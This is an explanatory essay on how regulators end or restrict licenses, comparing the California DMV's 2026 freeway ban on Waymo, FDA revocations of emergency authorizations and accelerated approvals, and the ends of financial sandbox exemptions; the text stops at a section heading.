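Waymo started offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The following spring, its cars began driving into lanes that road crews had closed. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) gives the dates from Waymo's federal filing. One car did so in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, five incidents followed on April 19, and seven cars entered active construction lanes in the Bay Area on May 18. These add up to the 13 incidents that ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported.

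The California DMV had held its new powers for three weeks by then, but Waymo acted first. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving, which the company said it did "voluntarily" (Quartz, 2026). In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. The software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). According to Quartz, the system might miss the closure signs or give too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo started updating the software on June 16, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). By July 29 its cars were returning to freeways, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

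The problem came back. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) summarizes Waymo's later recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

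On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway. The order amended both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. A spokesman told reporters that the freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. That finding allowed the department to act without notice. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) adds that the department said the restrictions and corrections that followed the May 18 incidents had failed.

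To return to the freeways, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations there, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The restriction has no end date. Waymo may keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its service on city streets continues. It provides more than half a million trips a week across all its markets.

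Waymo responded that the closures on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. It has also defended its record with the aggregate crash statistics, which do not cover freeways. But it went further than the order required and stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

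On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, and according to Rivers each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for hand signals by November 6. As of November 30 it had no final repair for the closed-lane problem and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Neither Waymo nor the department has given a date for their return to freeways.

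### What the power to restrict changed

The department restricted Waymo five days after the incident on Interstate 280, although there had been no collision. It had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise after a serious injury. The department's new powers can explain only part of the difference. Police saw the Waymo incident themselves and a video of it circulated widely, whereas Cruise's omission delayed the department's access to the full footage by ten days.

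The restriction is easy to justify even though nobody was hurt. It lengthens some trips but prevents cars from hitting road workers at freeway speed, so even a small risk of such a collision is enough reason to act. The eleven intrusions without a collision offer little reassurance. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they rule out only a collision rate above about 24% per intrusion. The true bound is even weaker because several of the cars entered the same closure, so the intrusions were not all independent.

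Under the 2023 rule, the department would have had to choose between suspending some or all of Waymo's service and asking the company to limit it voluntarily. Cruise's agreement to halve its fleet in August 2023 suggests that asking can work, and Waymo restricted its own service in May 2026 without an order. The formal power adds control over when service resumes. A company that pauses voluntarily can normally decide for itself when it has fixed the problem. Waymo resumed in July after its software update, and by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again. Since November 11, Waymo has had to convince the department that the problem is fixed before it can resume.

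The power would have been less useful against Cruise. Under today's rules, the department could have let Cruise keep carrying paying passengers but required a human driver in every car. A driver could have prevented the pull-over maneuver, but no limit on hours, roads or fleet size would have made the company's reports more reliable. Restrictions work when the authority knows where the danger is, and a license holder that withholds evidence keeps it from knowing.

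A restriction can be too narrow even when the company is forthcoming. The department treated Waymo's fault as a freeway problem, but city streets have construction zones too, and the hand-signal recall concerns intersections. NHTSA is also investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo cars for passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a software fix. The open recall gives the department grounds to suspend every affected car in California. The argument against suspension is that the interim remedy already keeps those cars away from closed freeway lanes.

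Waymo's fixes for construction zones and school buses both appear to have fallen short, which matters for the decision to lift the restriction. A description of a software change would have looked convincing in July. The supervised freeway tests could provide better evidence if the department compares intrusions per mile before and after the new fix. It may have to request the figures, because the 2026 rules require companies to report each car's total miles every quarter but not its freeway miles.

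## How do medical regulators withdraw emergency and early approvals?

California's DMV has to find fault with the cars or the company that runs them before it can take away a deployment permit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, can end an emergency use authorization (EUA) even if the product itself has not changed, because a better one has become available or the virus has changed. The agency cites side effects as a reason for only one of the 18 entries on its list of ended COVID-19 authorizations for drugs, vaccines and related products.

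Accelerated approval also lets Americans get a drug before the usual proof exists. The company sells the drug while it runs the trial meant to confirm the benefit. A failed trial can end either an emergency authorization or an accelerated approval. The FDA took ten days to act after one failed trial and four years after another.

### How an EUA begins and ends

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets out a sequence of decisions. First, a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a serious threat of one. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) then declares that the situation justifies emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as diagnostic tests. Only then can the FDA authorize individual products, each of which must meet these criteria:

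- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Ordinary approval, by contrast, requires substantial evidence that a drug works, usually from controlled trials.

FDA's *FAQs* on the end of the COVID-19 emergency list three grounds for revoking an individual EUA: the circumstances that justified it no longer exist, the product no longer meets the criteria for issuing an EUA, or other circumstances make revocation "appropriate to protect the public health or safety." Under the second ground, the FDA doesn't have to prove that a product is dangerous or useless, only that it could no longer justify issuing the EUA. The statute leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard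 to challenge in court. It does not require a hearing, but the FDA must publish its reasons.

When the HHS secretary ends a declaration, every emergency use authorization based on it ends on the same date, regardless of how the product has performed. The secretary has to give advance notice so that holders can dispose of their stock. In February 2023, HHS ended the authorization of a test for enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, this way, almost eight years after the FDA had granted it.

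An EUA declaration has no expiry date. A public health emergency, which HHS declares under a different law, lapses after 90 days unless the secretary extends it. HHS extended the COVID-19 emergency every three months until it ended on May 11, 2023, but the EUAs did not depend on it and continued by default. Two months earlier, HHS's *COVID–19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023) had amended the finding behind the EUAs to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one.

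Under section 564(f)(2), a revoked EUA stays in effect for a patient who received the unapproved product while the EUA was in force, to the extent that the patient's physician finds continued use necessary. The clause makes no exception for products whose EUAs the FDA revoked for safety reasons, so it relies on physicians to stop using them when they should. It also doesn't require the manufacturer to keep supplying the product.

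### Eighteen exits

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* archive lists the drugs, vaccines and other products whose COVID-19 authorizations have ended. The table groups them by the main reason given. The reasons for the three vaccines in the second row come from a separate official notice.

| Main reason given | EUAs | Products |
|---|---|---|
| The maker asked, or had stopped offering the product | 9 | Five antibody treatments, the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, two sedatives, a dialysis system |
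| Approved products were available | 4 | The Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines, a dialysis fluid |
| Ordinary approval replaced the EUA | 1 | Remdesivir |
| The virus became resistant | 1 | Bamlanivimab on its own |
| The drug was unlikely to work and had serious side effects | 1 | Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine |
| No reason in the archive | 2 | Tocilizumab, convalescent plasma |

Makers initiated half of the exits, but classifying them that way can hide what went wrong. The FDA had already barred all five antibody treatments wherever resistant variants were common, so their makers were giving up licenses with little or no remaining value. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine had lost most of its market after a safety restriction. In an older case, Roche asked the FDA on March 10, 2017, to withdraw the license for its Zika test, citing "technical performance and business considerations,"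 and the agency did so three days later. A count limited to revocations that the FDA justified by a product's failings would exclude that case.

Other requests appear to have been made for purely commercial reasons. In March 2022 the FDA revoked the EUAs of five COVID-19 tests that their makers were not distributing (FDAnews, *FDA Revokes Five Authorizations for COVID-19 Diagnostics*, 2022).

*Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* followed 23 drugs that received emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for COVID-19. It found that by the end of July 2023, more than two months after the public health emergency ended, five had won full approval, five had lost their EUAs and 13 were still under emergency authorization.

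### Hydroxychloroquine, the drug that failed

On March 28, 2020, the FDA issued an emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, to treat hospitalized COVID-19 patients. The authorization covered only doses donated to the national stockpile, and only patients who could not join a clinical trial. The second limit was useful because an emergency license can undermine the trial that would test the drug. Patients who can get the drug anyway have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

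The decisive evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. On June 5, its investigators announced that 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those on usual care. The drug's effect plausibly lay between a 2% reduction and a 26% increase in the risk of death, so a worthwhile benefit was very unlikely. The investigators immediately stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine group.

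The FDA revoked the EUA on June 15. Its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* cited the trial result, evidence that the suggested doses were unlikely to kill the virus, and serious side effects on the heart. The FDA therefore concluded that the product no longer met two of the original criteria. The federal agency that had requested the EUA also asked for its revocation, so nobody with a stake in the license resisted.

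Before the FDA acted, *The Lancet* published an observational study on May 22 that linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial, and France's drug regulator stopped trials from enrolling new patients but let those already on the drug finish their treatment. Early in June, some of the study's authors retracted it because they could not audit the data. *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts that the WHO trial's safety monitors had by then reviewed the deaths among its own patients and found no reason to change the protocol. The pauses were based on data that nobody could verify, but they were short and easy to undo. The FDA was making a lasting decision and based it on a randomized trial.

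Patients who had started treatment from the stockpile could continue if their doctors thought it necessary, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *FDA revokes EUAs for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine for COVID-19 treatment*. Doctors could also still write ordinary prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine, because it has full approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. Ending an experimental license for a new use does not take a product off the market if it already has an ordinary license for another use.

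### When the product stays the same and the world changes

The FDA authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody made by Eli Lilly, for emergency use on November 9, 2020, and revoked the authorization on April 16, 2021. It did so because resistant variants of the virus had spread, not because it had found that the drug had become more dangerous. Doctors had no test that could show which variant a patient had, so the agency could not limit the drug to the patients it would still help.

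For later antibodies, the FDA used location in place of the missing test, allowing each drug only in regions where the circulating variants were susceptible to it. On January 24, 2022, after the Omicron variant had spread, it stopped the use of two antibody combinations, one from Lilly and one from Regeneron, but left both EUAs in place. It revoked Lilly's in December 2023 and Regeneron's in December 2024, both at the company's request and after the last stocks had expired. Until then, the EUAs did not allow use in any region. This worked as a suspension, since the agency could have reopened a region if a susceptible variant had returned.

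Doctors may not comply with an order to stop using a treatment, and the FDA's order to stop using two monoclonal antibody treatments for COVID-19 was controversial. The government required hospitals to report each week how many courses of the two treatments they had given and how many they still held. *Administration of Anti–SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies After US Food and Drug Administration Deauthorization* used those reports, a kind of record that most withdrawn products lack, to track use after the order.

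The FDA restricted its emergency authorization of Chinese respirators in several ways before ending it. On April 3, 2020, when protective masks were scarce, the agency issued a single EUA for many Chinese models that had no American approval. Government tests then found that some of them filtered poorly. FDA's *Revoked EUAs for Non-NIOSH-Approved Disposable Filtering Facepiece Respirators* records that on May 7 the agency dropped the rule under which those models had qualified and removed masks made by about 50 manufacturers. In October it stopped adding new models but let hospitals keep using those already on the list. On June 30, 2021, it announced that the authorization would end six days later because approved masks were plentiful again.

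In the same round of revocations, the FDA ended 13 EUAs for systems that cleaned used masks or reduced the germs on them so hospital staff could reuse them. The holders of all 13 had requested this, according to the FDA. Reusing a mask was better than having none but worse than having a new one. Under the threshold rule, the benefit lost by stopping had shrunk, so the FDA could be right to stop without new evidence of harm.

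The FDA can also use the requirement that no approved alternative exist to convert an emergency use authorization (EUA) into an ordinary license. On May 23, 2019, it allowed InBios to market its Zika test permanently and revoked the test's EUA the same day, because an approved product now existed. Under a strict reading of the requirement, that approval could have ended rival tests' EUAs too. The FDA gave three competitors time to catch up, leaving each EUA in place until it had cleared that company's own test, the last in June 2020.

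### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorized the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for emergency use on February 27, 2021. On April 13, the agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause after six women developed a rare and dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelet counts following vaccination. About 6.8 million people had received a dose by then. The recommendation was not binding and the emergency use authorization remained in force, but vaccination sites across the country stopped using the vaccine almost immediately.

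The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses. They had used the pause to look for more cases and to tell doctors how to recognize the condition, since heparin, a common treatment for clots, can make it worse. On May 5, 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not get or would not accept another one. By then it had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal.

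The estimated risk rose from 0.9 cases per million doses at the pause, when regulators knew of six cases, to 1.9 when the pause ended and 3.2 at the restriction. An early count like this is likely to be too low. The clots typically appear one or two weeks after the injection, so the most recently vaccinated people had not had time to fall ill, and doctors were unlikely to connect a rare clot with a vaccine before anyone had warned them of the link.

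Even the final figure is small compared with the risk from COVID-19, so the agencies' response makes sense only because other vaccines were available. The United States had plenty of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which did not cause this condition, and most people could take one of those instead of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. A country with no other vaccine could reasonably have kept using Johnson & Johnson's on the same evidence.

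On May 22, 2023, the manufacturer asked the FDA to withdraw the EUA. The last doses the government bought had expired, nobody was ordering more, and the company did not plan to update the vaccine for new variants. The FDA revoked the EUA on June 1. The safety decisions had reduced demand, and the vaccine's weaker protection probably had too.

### The vaccine revocations of August 2025

On August 27, 2025, the FDA revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax COVID-19 vaccines on the third ground, the protection of public health or safety. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) gives two main reasons: approved vaccines existed for everyone aged 65 or over and for younger people with a high-risk condition, and widespread immunity had reduced severe illness and deaths. The notice also states that "safety concerns were not the basis" for the decision.

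HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the revocations as keeping a promise. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Kennedy said the day's actions had achieved four goals, including ending the COVID-19 emergency and demanding placebo-controlled trials. The same day, the FDA approved updated vaccines for people at higher risk: Moderna's from the age of six months, Pfizer's from five years and Novavax's from 12 years.

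The new approvals did not cover everyone the EUAs had covered. Pfizer's vaccine was no longer authorized for children under five, and healthy young children had no vaccine that the FDA had approved or authorized for them. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which a week earlier had recommended vaccinating all children aged 6 to 23 months, objected to the narrower access. Its case for that recommendation was strongest for babies, who are at relatively high risk of severe COVID-19. The FDA's point about widespread immunity is also weakest for babies, because most have no immunity from earlier infections or doses.

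The FDA's position also has some merit. An EUA is supposed to be temporary, and the agency's leaders argued that for healthy people at low risk, new trials should show a benefit before the FDA gives ordinary approval. But a regulator can ask for such a trial without first withdrawing the product. Approved vaccines existed only for "certain individuals" in the age groups that the EUAs had covered, so the FDA would have had difficulty arguing that every user had an approved alternative. That may explain why it used the vaguest of its three grounds, which let it end the licenses without finding that the vaccines were unsafe or ineffective, or that every user had an alternative.

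### What is still in force

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* lists six COVID-19 drugs that still have emergency use authorizations (EUAs) as of December 2026. All six depend on a declaration that took effect on March 27, 2020. Two of them, Paxlovid and baricitinib, have full approval for adults and need the EUA only for younger patients. The other four are Lagevrio, Pemgarda, Gohibic and Kineret.

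On June 29, 2026, Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified any of the COVID-19 declarations. Three, covering tests, respirators and other medical devices, will end on December 26, 2026, and the one for drugs will end on June 29, 2027. In a statement quoted by Respiratory Therapy, Kennedy said the terminations would show that "emergency authorities are temporary and targeted." By the time the last EUA ends, the drug declaration will have lasted more than seven years, four of them after the public health emergency ended.

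The FDA does not intend to object if a company keeps selling its device after the deadline while the agency decides on its application for ordinary marketing permission, as long as the agency accepted that application before December 26, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. This resembles the rule that keeps other federal licenses in force during a timely renewal, but it is a policy of not enforcing the law, so companies have no right to it.

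Some licenses from older emergencies also remain. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* overview still lists tests for the H7N9 influenza virus and Middle East respiratory syndrome that were first authorized in 2013. It also lists an injector for nerve-agent poisoning whose EUA remained in effect after the FDA approved a version of the product in 2018.

### Accelerated approval and the case of Makena

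The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when patients with AIDS were dying before trials could show which drugs prolonged life. Under this program, the agency may approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the agency may withdraw the approval.

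An accelerated approval has no expiry date, so a late trial benefits the holder. About 165 cancer drugs received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2021, and 69 of them had received full approval, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. The rest include recent approvals whose trials were not yet due, so not all of them can be counted as failures.

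Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in February 2011. The approval was based on a trial of 463 women, in which about 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA also wanted evidence that the drug improved babies' health.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, began in 2009, but its results were not released until March 2019. It was slow partly because American doctors already treated Makena as standard care, so few women in the United States would risk getting a placebo. The company recruited most participants in Russia and Ukraine. Among about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo, and babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

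The withdrawal then took four years:

- In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favor of withdrawal.
- In October 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw the approval, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing.
- In October 2022 the FDA held the hearing, after which the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market.
- In April 2023 the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect.

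Covis, by then the manufacturer, wanted to keep selling the drug to women at high risk while it ran more studies, and its case had some merit. The women in PROLONG had a much lower risk of premature birth than those in the first trial, and far fewer of them were Black Americans, a group with a high rate of premature birth. PROLONG also could not rule out a moderate benefit, because its results were consistent with anything from a 29% reduction to a 26% increase in the risk of birth before 35 weeks.

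But the company had promised to confirm the drug's benefit and had not done so. The FDA's drug center looked for a group of women in whom the drug worked and found none. If an inconclusive trial were enough to keep a drug on the market, companies would have a reason to run small confirmatory trials, which are more likely to be inconclusive than large ones.

In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena but asked for several months so that women already on the drug could finish their injections. The FDA refused the delay. If Makena had been an unapproved product under an EUA, Section 564(f)(2) would have let each woman's doctor decide whether she should finish. The FDA's decision seems better for a drug with known risks and no demonstrated benefit, since a patient loses nothing by stopping a treatment that doesn't work.

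### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, while the Makena decision was pending, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency must set the trial's conditions, such as enrollment targets and a completion date, by the time of approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now a violation.

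The act also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter procedure. The FDA must explain the proposed withdrawal, invite public comment, and let the company appeal in writing and meet the commissioner or a deputy. It must also consult outside advisers if the company asks and they have not already considered the matter.

Late trials were a large part of the problem. In September 2022 the HHS inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had missed their original completion dates, some by more than five years.

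Withdrawals of cancer drugs may have become faster even before the reform. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, 29 had won ordinary approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so some of the ordinary approvals rested on weaker evidence. The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the period. Part of that fall may come from the study's cutoff date, since a use approved in 2017 could not have lasted 9.9 years by 2023.

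The FDA first used the new procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It gave the drug accelerated approval in February 2021 and warned that July that patients in the confirmatory trial were dying sooner on Pepaxto than on the comparison drug. The company, Oncopeptides, stopped selling it in the United States in October but later contested the withdrawal. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024. The process took about seven months, compared with 30 for Makena.

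### Why some exits took days and others years

The table compares four licenses that ended after a confirmatory or other randomized trial had unfavorable results. In the European example, regulators revoked the conditional authorization of olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue cancer, after a trial found that adding it to standard chemotherapy did not help patients live longer. Conditional authorization is the nearest European equivalent of accelerated approval.

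| Product | Trial result or warning | License ended | Gap | Maker or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine (EUA) | June 5, 2020 | June 15, 2020 | 10 days | Asked for revocation |
| Olaratumab (European Union) | January 2019 | July 2019 | 6 months | Cooperated |
| Pepaxto (accelerated approval) | July 2021 | February 2024 | 31 months | Contested it |
| Makena (accelerated approval) | March 2019 | April 2023 | 49 months | Contested it |

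The holder's willingness to cooperate seems to explain most of the difference. Even an accelerated approval can end quickly when the holder cooperates. In September 2024, Pfizer withdrew its sickle cell drug Oxbryta worldwide, about two months after European regulators began to review deaths in its trials. Covis was still selling the product it was defending, and the law at the time entitled it to a hearing. A company that earns money during a dispute has a reason to prolong it. The agency that sponsored hydroxychloroquine did not have that reason because it was not selling the drug.

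Procedure matters mainly when the holder resists. Under section 564, the FDA could have revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA almost as quickly if its sponsor had objected. But this process gives holders less protection against a bad decision. In August 2025, vaccine makers had no right to a hearing before the FDA revoked their EUAs, even though it did not consider the vaccines unsafe.

The 2022 reform shortens the formal dispute, but much of the delay came before the dispute began. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena 19 months after PROLONG's result, and Pepaxto two years after its warning about the drug. The new procedure sets no deadline for the agency to start withdrawal proceedings. The FDA may have felt less urgency about Pepaxto because it was already off the American market, but women were still receiving Makena.

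The longest delay for Makena was the eight years between its approval and the trial result. The RECOVERY trial had a result on hydroxychloroquine in under three months, because deaths among hospital patients happen quickly and British hospitals enrolled thousands of people at once. The olaratumab trial had started more than a year before the drug's European approval, so most of its patients had joined before they could easily get the drug elsewhere. Requiring trials to start early, as the reform allows, could therefore save more time than its shorter appeals.

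European law also makes a conditional authorization expire after one year unless it is renewed. The company has to apply for each renewal, so regulators regularly review whether it has produced the promised evidence. They often renew year after year. But a company with an overdue trial has to ask for more time, whereas in the United States the FDA has to start proceedings to withdraw the approval.

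## How do financial sandbox tests end?

In June 2022, two American financial companies, Upstart and Payactiv, asked a regulator to end the exemptions it had given them, and both stayed in business. The exemptions protected them from penalties for activities they believed were legal anyway, so they could give up the protection and keep offering their products. Most start-ups in the British sandbox can't do this, because they need the regulator's authorization to operate. Covis was in a similar position when it fought to keep Makena's approval, because it could not sell the drug without it.

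### From restricted to full authorization in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox to applications in June 2016. It can waive or modify some of its own rules for a test, but not national or international law. As the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* explains, a firm that carries out a regulated activity still needs authorization or registration. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the usual sequence for a new firm:

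1. The FCA screens the application in two or three weeks, and a panel of senior staff then takes 8 to 12 weeks to accept or reject it.
2. The firm applies for restricted authorization, which allows it to run the agreed test and nothing more.
3. It tests the product on real customers for about six months, under an agreed plan and safeguards.
4. Within three months of finishing, it submits a final report on the results.
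5. If the test succeeded, it can apply to have the restrictions removed and become a fully authorized firm.

The last step is a conversion, which the firm must apply for. The FCA does not explain in this guidance what happens to a firm whose test fails or that never applies, but the restrictions largely determine the outcome. The authorization covers only the agreed test, so the firm may not expand, and it may not carry on any regulated business after the test ends. The authorization can remain in place, unused, until the firm gives it up or the FCA cancels it. British law allows the FCA to cancel a permission that a firm has not used for 12 months.

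An established bank that tests a new app already has full authorization, so if the test fails, it loses at most a waiver or a "no enforcement action" letter (the FCA's form of no-action letter), either of which would have ended with the test anyway.

Every firm must also write an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes several from the first year. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover any such loans.

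### Written grounds for ending a test early

According to *Exit Routes*, published by the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), a test can end early if it has not achieved its purpose, if the firm breaches a requirement, or if the firm decides to leave. It can also end if the product's risks outweigh its benefits and cannot be mitigated during testing.

The ground about risks resembles the threshold rule for stopping a trial, since it requires weighing harm against benefit. It applies only if the firm can't reduce the risk in time, so milder remedies come first. The central bank does not specify how strong the evidence must be, or who has to show that a risk can't be reduced. These gaps matter less because the bank can order a firm to cease its services immediately "in all circumstances." The ground about purpose lets the bank end a test that is harmless but isn't producing any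 knowledge.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, issued its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* in 2025 and withdrew it four months later. The statement allowed the CFPB to terminate an approval if the firm did not comply in good faith with its terms, if a change in the law undermined the approval, or if the product did not "perform as anticipated in the application." The last ground covered any risk to consumers that materialized, whether or not the firm had predicted it. The CFPB did not have to weigh that risk against the product's benefits, so on paper its threshold for acting was lower than the Emirati central bank's. It could give the firm six months to wind the product down, unless consumers would continue to suffer injury in the meantime.

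| | FCA | CBUAE | CFPB policy of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new firm receives | Usually restricted authorization | Permission to test in the sandbox | Protection from liability under named laws |
| End of the term | After about six months, the firm applies to lift the restrictions | The central bank decides whether the firm can apply for a license | After two years, protection expires unless the Bureau extends it |
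| Early exit because of harm | The firm's exit plan must allow closure at any point | Risks outweigh benefits and cannot be mitigated | The product does not perform as anticipated |
| What ends | The regulated activity | The service | The protection |

The most important difference is in the table's last row. In the United Arab Emirates, a firm must stop the activity it was testing if the central bank does not consider it ready to apply for a license. An American firm that lost its approval lost only a defense against certain legal claims.

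### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine-learning model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. Besides the usual financial data, the model has used information such as which university an applicant attended. Such a model can disadvantage a racial group without anyone intending it if its inputs correlate with race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and at the time the Bureau's rules also covered unintended disparities, known as disparate impact.

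The Bureau issued its first no-action letter in September 2017, to Upstart, and gave the company a second one, for 36 months, on November 30, 2020. It promised not to charge the company with violating the act through its model. Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks after the second letter. In 2021, Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform.

The letter required Upstart to tell the Bureau about significant changes to the model before making them. According to the CFPB, the company gave notice on April 13, 2022, that it would add a large number of new variables. The Bureau asked for more time to study them. Upstart responded by applying to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would have ended it on May 30. It said it needed to keep its models accurate during significant economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial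 services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). The Bureau treated the application as a request to terminate the letter and ended it on June 8, eight weeks after Upstart's notice and nearly 18 months early.

Upstart's complaint was reasonable, because a lender whose model relies on last year's economy may misjudge who will repay, which hurts borrowers as well as investors. But the Bureau had a reason to be slow. According to a summary of its order in Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the Bureau stated that it had never done the analysis needed to determine whether the model violated the act. It also worried that the public would mistake the letter for an endorsement, and concluded that keeping the letter in force responsibly would require closer monitoring of every change.

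The Bureau had therefore protected the model for almost five years without answering the main question about it. Upstart had agreed to outside monitoring after nonprofit groups objected to its use of educational data, but the monitor didn't settle the question either. In its final report, published after the letter had ended, the monitor identified "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. A disparity does not prove a violation, because a lender could defend it by showing that the model served a legitimate need that a less discriminatory model could not meet. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance, and the monitor ended the arrangement. The experiment lacked an evaluation by the standard that Ranchordás sets for legal experiments.

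### Payactiv's sandbox order

Payactiv offers earned wage access, which lets employees draw before payday the wages they have earned. The company contracts with the employer, pays the employee early and recovers the money from the next paycheck. If the law treats this as a loan, the provider has to make the disclosures the Truth in Lending Act requires of lenders.

In November 2020 the Bureau issued an opinion that such a service is not credit if it meets certain conditions, including that employees pay nothing for it. Payactiv charged a $1 daily access fee. On December 30, 2020, the Bureau approved Payactiv's version individually through its sandbox, which gave the company a safe harbor from liability under the act. In October 2021, a group of 96 organizations and individuals urged the Bureau to regulate the whole industry as lending and criticized the Payactiv order in particular (Consumer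 Finance Monitor (2022)).

On June 3, 2022, the CFPB's enforcement office warned Payactiv that it might recommend terminating the company's order because Payactiv had made public statements that wrongly implied an endorsement. On June 21, Payactiv told the CFPB that it planned to change its fees. The order covered only the existing fee model, so the company would have needed the CFPB to modify it. Payactiv instead asked the CFPB to end the order, which it did on June 30.

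The Bureau announced this as a termination at Payactiv's request, which is accurate but incomplete. Payactiv already knew that the Bureau might expel it, which gave it a good reason to resign first. Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022) reported that Payactiv's stated reason was to make changes "without CFPB review." Both motives may have been real. An official count of exits would still record a voluntary departure, as the FDA's list does for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

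The two departures removed more than a fifth of the firms that had special treatment from the Bureau, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB's Innovation Sandbox Too Slow for Fast-Moving Startups*, so there had been fewer than ten such firms.

### Why the products outlived the exemptions

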